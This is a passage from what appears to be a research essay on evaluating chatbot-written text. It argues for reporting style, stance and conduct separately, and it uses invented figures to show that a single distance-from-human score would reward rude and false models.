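More importantly, nobody asked the participants whether a text suited its situation or whether they would mind receiving it. Sam might be hurt by the stiff message without ever suspecting that a chatbot wrote it. A more direct study would use longer texts, describe the situation, hide who wrote each text, ask how suitable each one is, and compare the ratings with the shift on each dimension. It would need many raters per text because Ji and colleagues' raters agreed poorly about register.

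### Separate scores for style, stance and conduct

Since the standards disagree, researchers should report surface style, stance and conduct separately and state the standard for each. For the three cases, the report might use these:

| Case | Style | Stance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condolence message | usage: distance from condolences that people wrote | readers: ratings by people who have been bereaved | fixed norm: no invented memories, nothing private revealed |
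| Propaganda pastiche | usage: distance from broadcasts of the period | request: one-sided, as the teacher asked | fixed norm: no false accusations against real people |
| Reply to a Scots speaker | usage: distance from outsiders' informal replies | readers: ratings by Scots speakers | request: a correct answer to the question |

The score for style is a distance, preferably with its direction; for stance, it is a rating or a judge's decision; and for conduct, it is the share of texts that break a stated rule. Researchers should choose the standards before they see the texts, because otherwise they can pick whichever standard makes a model look good or bad.

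If the standard comes from a developer, the report should also give its version. A terse model might fail a test based on OpenAI's old default of warmth but pass one based on the October 2026 Spec, without having changed. A developer can also make its models pass by writing easier rules, which is a reason to keep human texts and independent readers in the comparison.

Combining everything into one distance from human behaviour would be simpler, but it would reward the wrong models. Suppose that on some forum 10% of human replies insult someone and 20% contain a false claim. An overall score might combine the gap in style with the gaps in these two rates:

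> distance = √(style gap² + insult gap² + falsehood gap²)

All the values below are invented, and a lower distance counts as better.

| Model | Style gap | Insults | False claims | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, copies people in everything | 0 | 10% | 20% | 0 |
| B, copies only their style | 0 | 0% | 2% | 0.21 |
| C, stiff style, human faults | 0.15 | 10% | 20% | 0.15 |

Model A scores best because it is as rude and as unreliable as the forum. Model C also scores better than Model B, although Model C's style is worse and it insults and misleads more people. Maximum mean discrepancy would have the same defect if insults were among its features. If developers used such a score as a reward in training, they would teach the model to insult people as often as the forum's human users do.

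It is safer to set a limit on each kind of misconduct, and compare style only among the models that stay within it, than to average penalties for insults and falsehoods with style scores. Averaging lets good style make up for false claims. A model with 0.95 for style and 0.50 for honesty would have the same average as one with 0.70 and 0.75. The limits also have to allow for what the user requested, so an insult that is part of the shopkeeper's role would still be a fault in a reply to someone asking about pharmacy hours.
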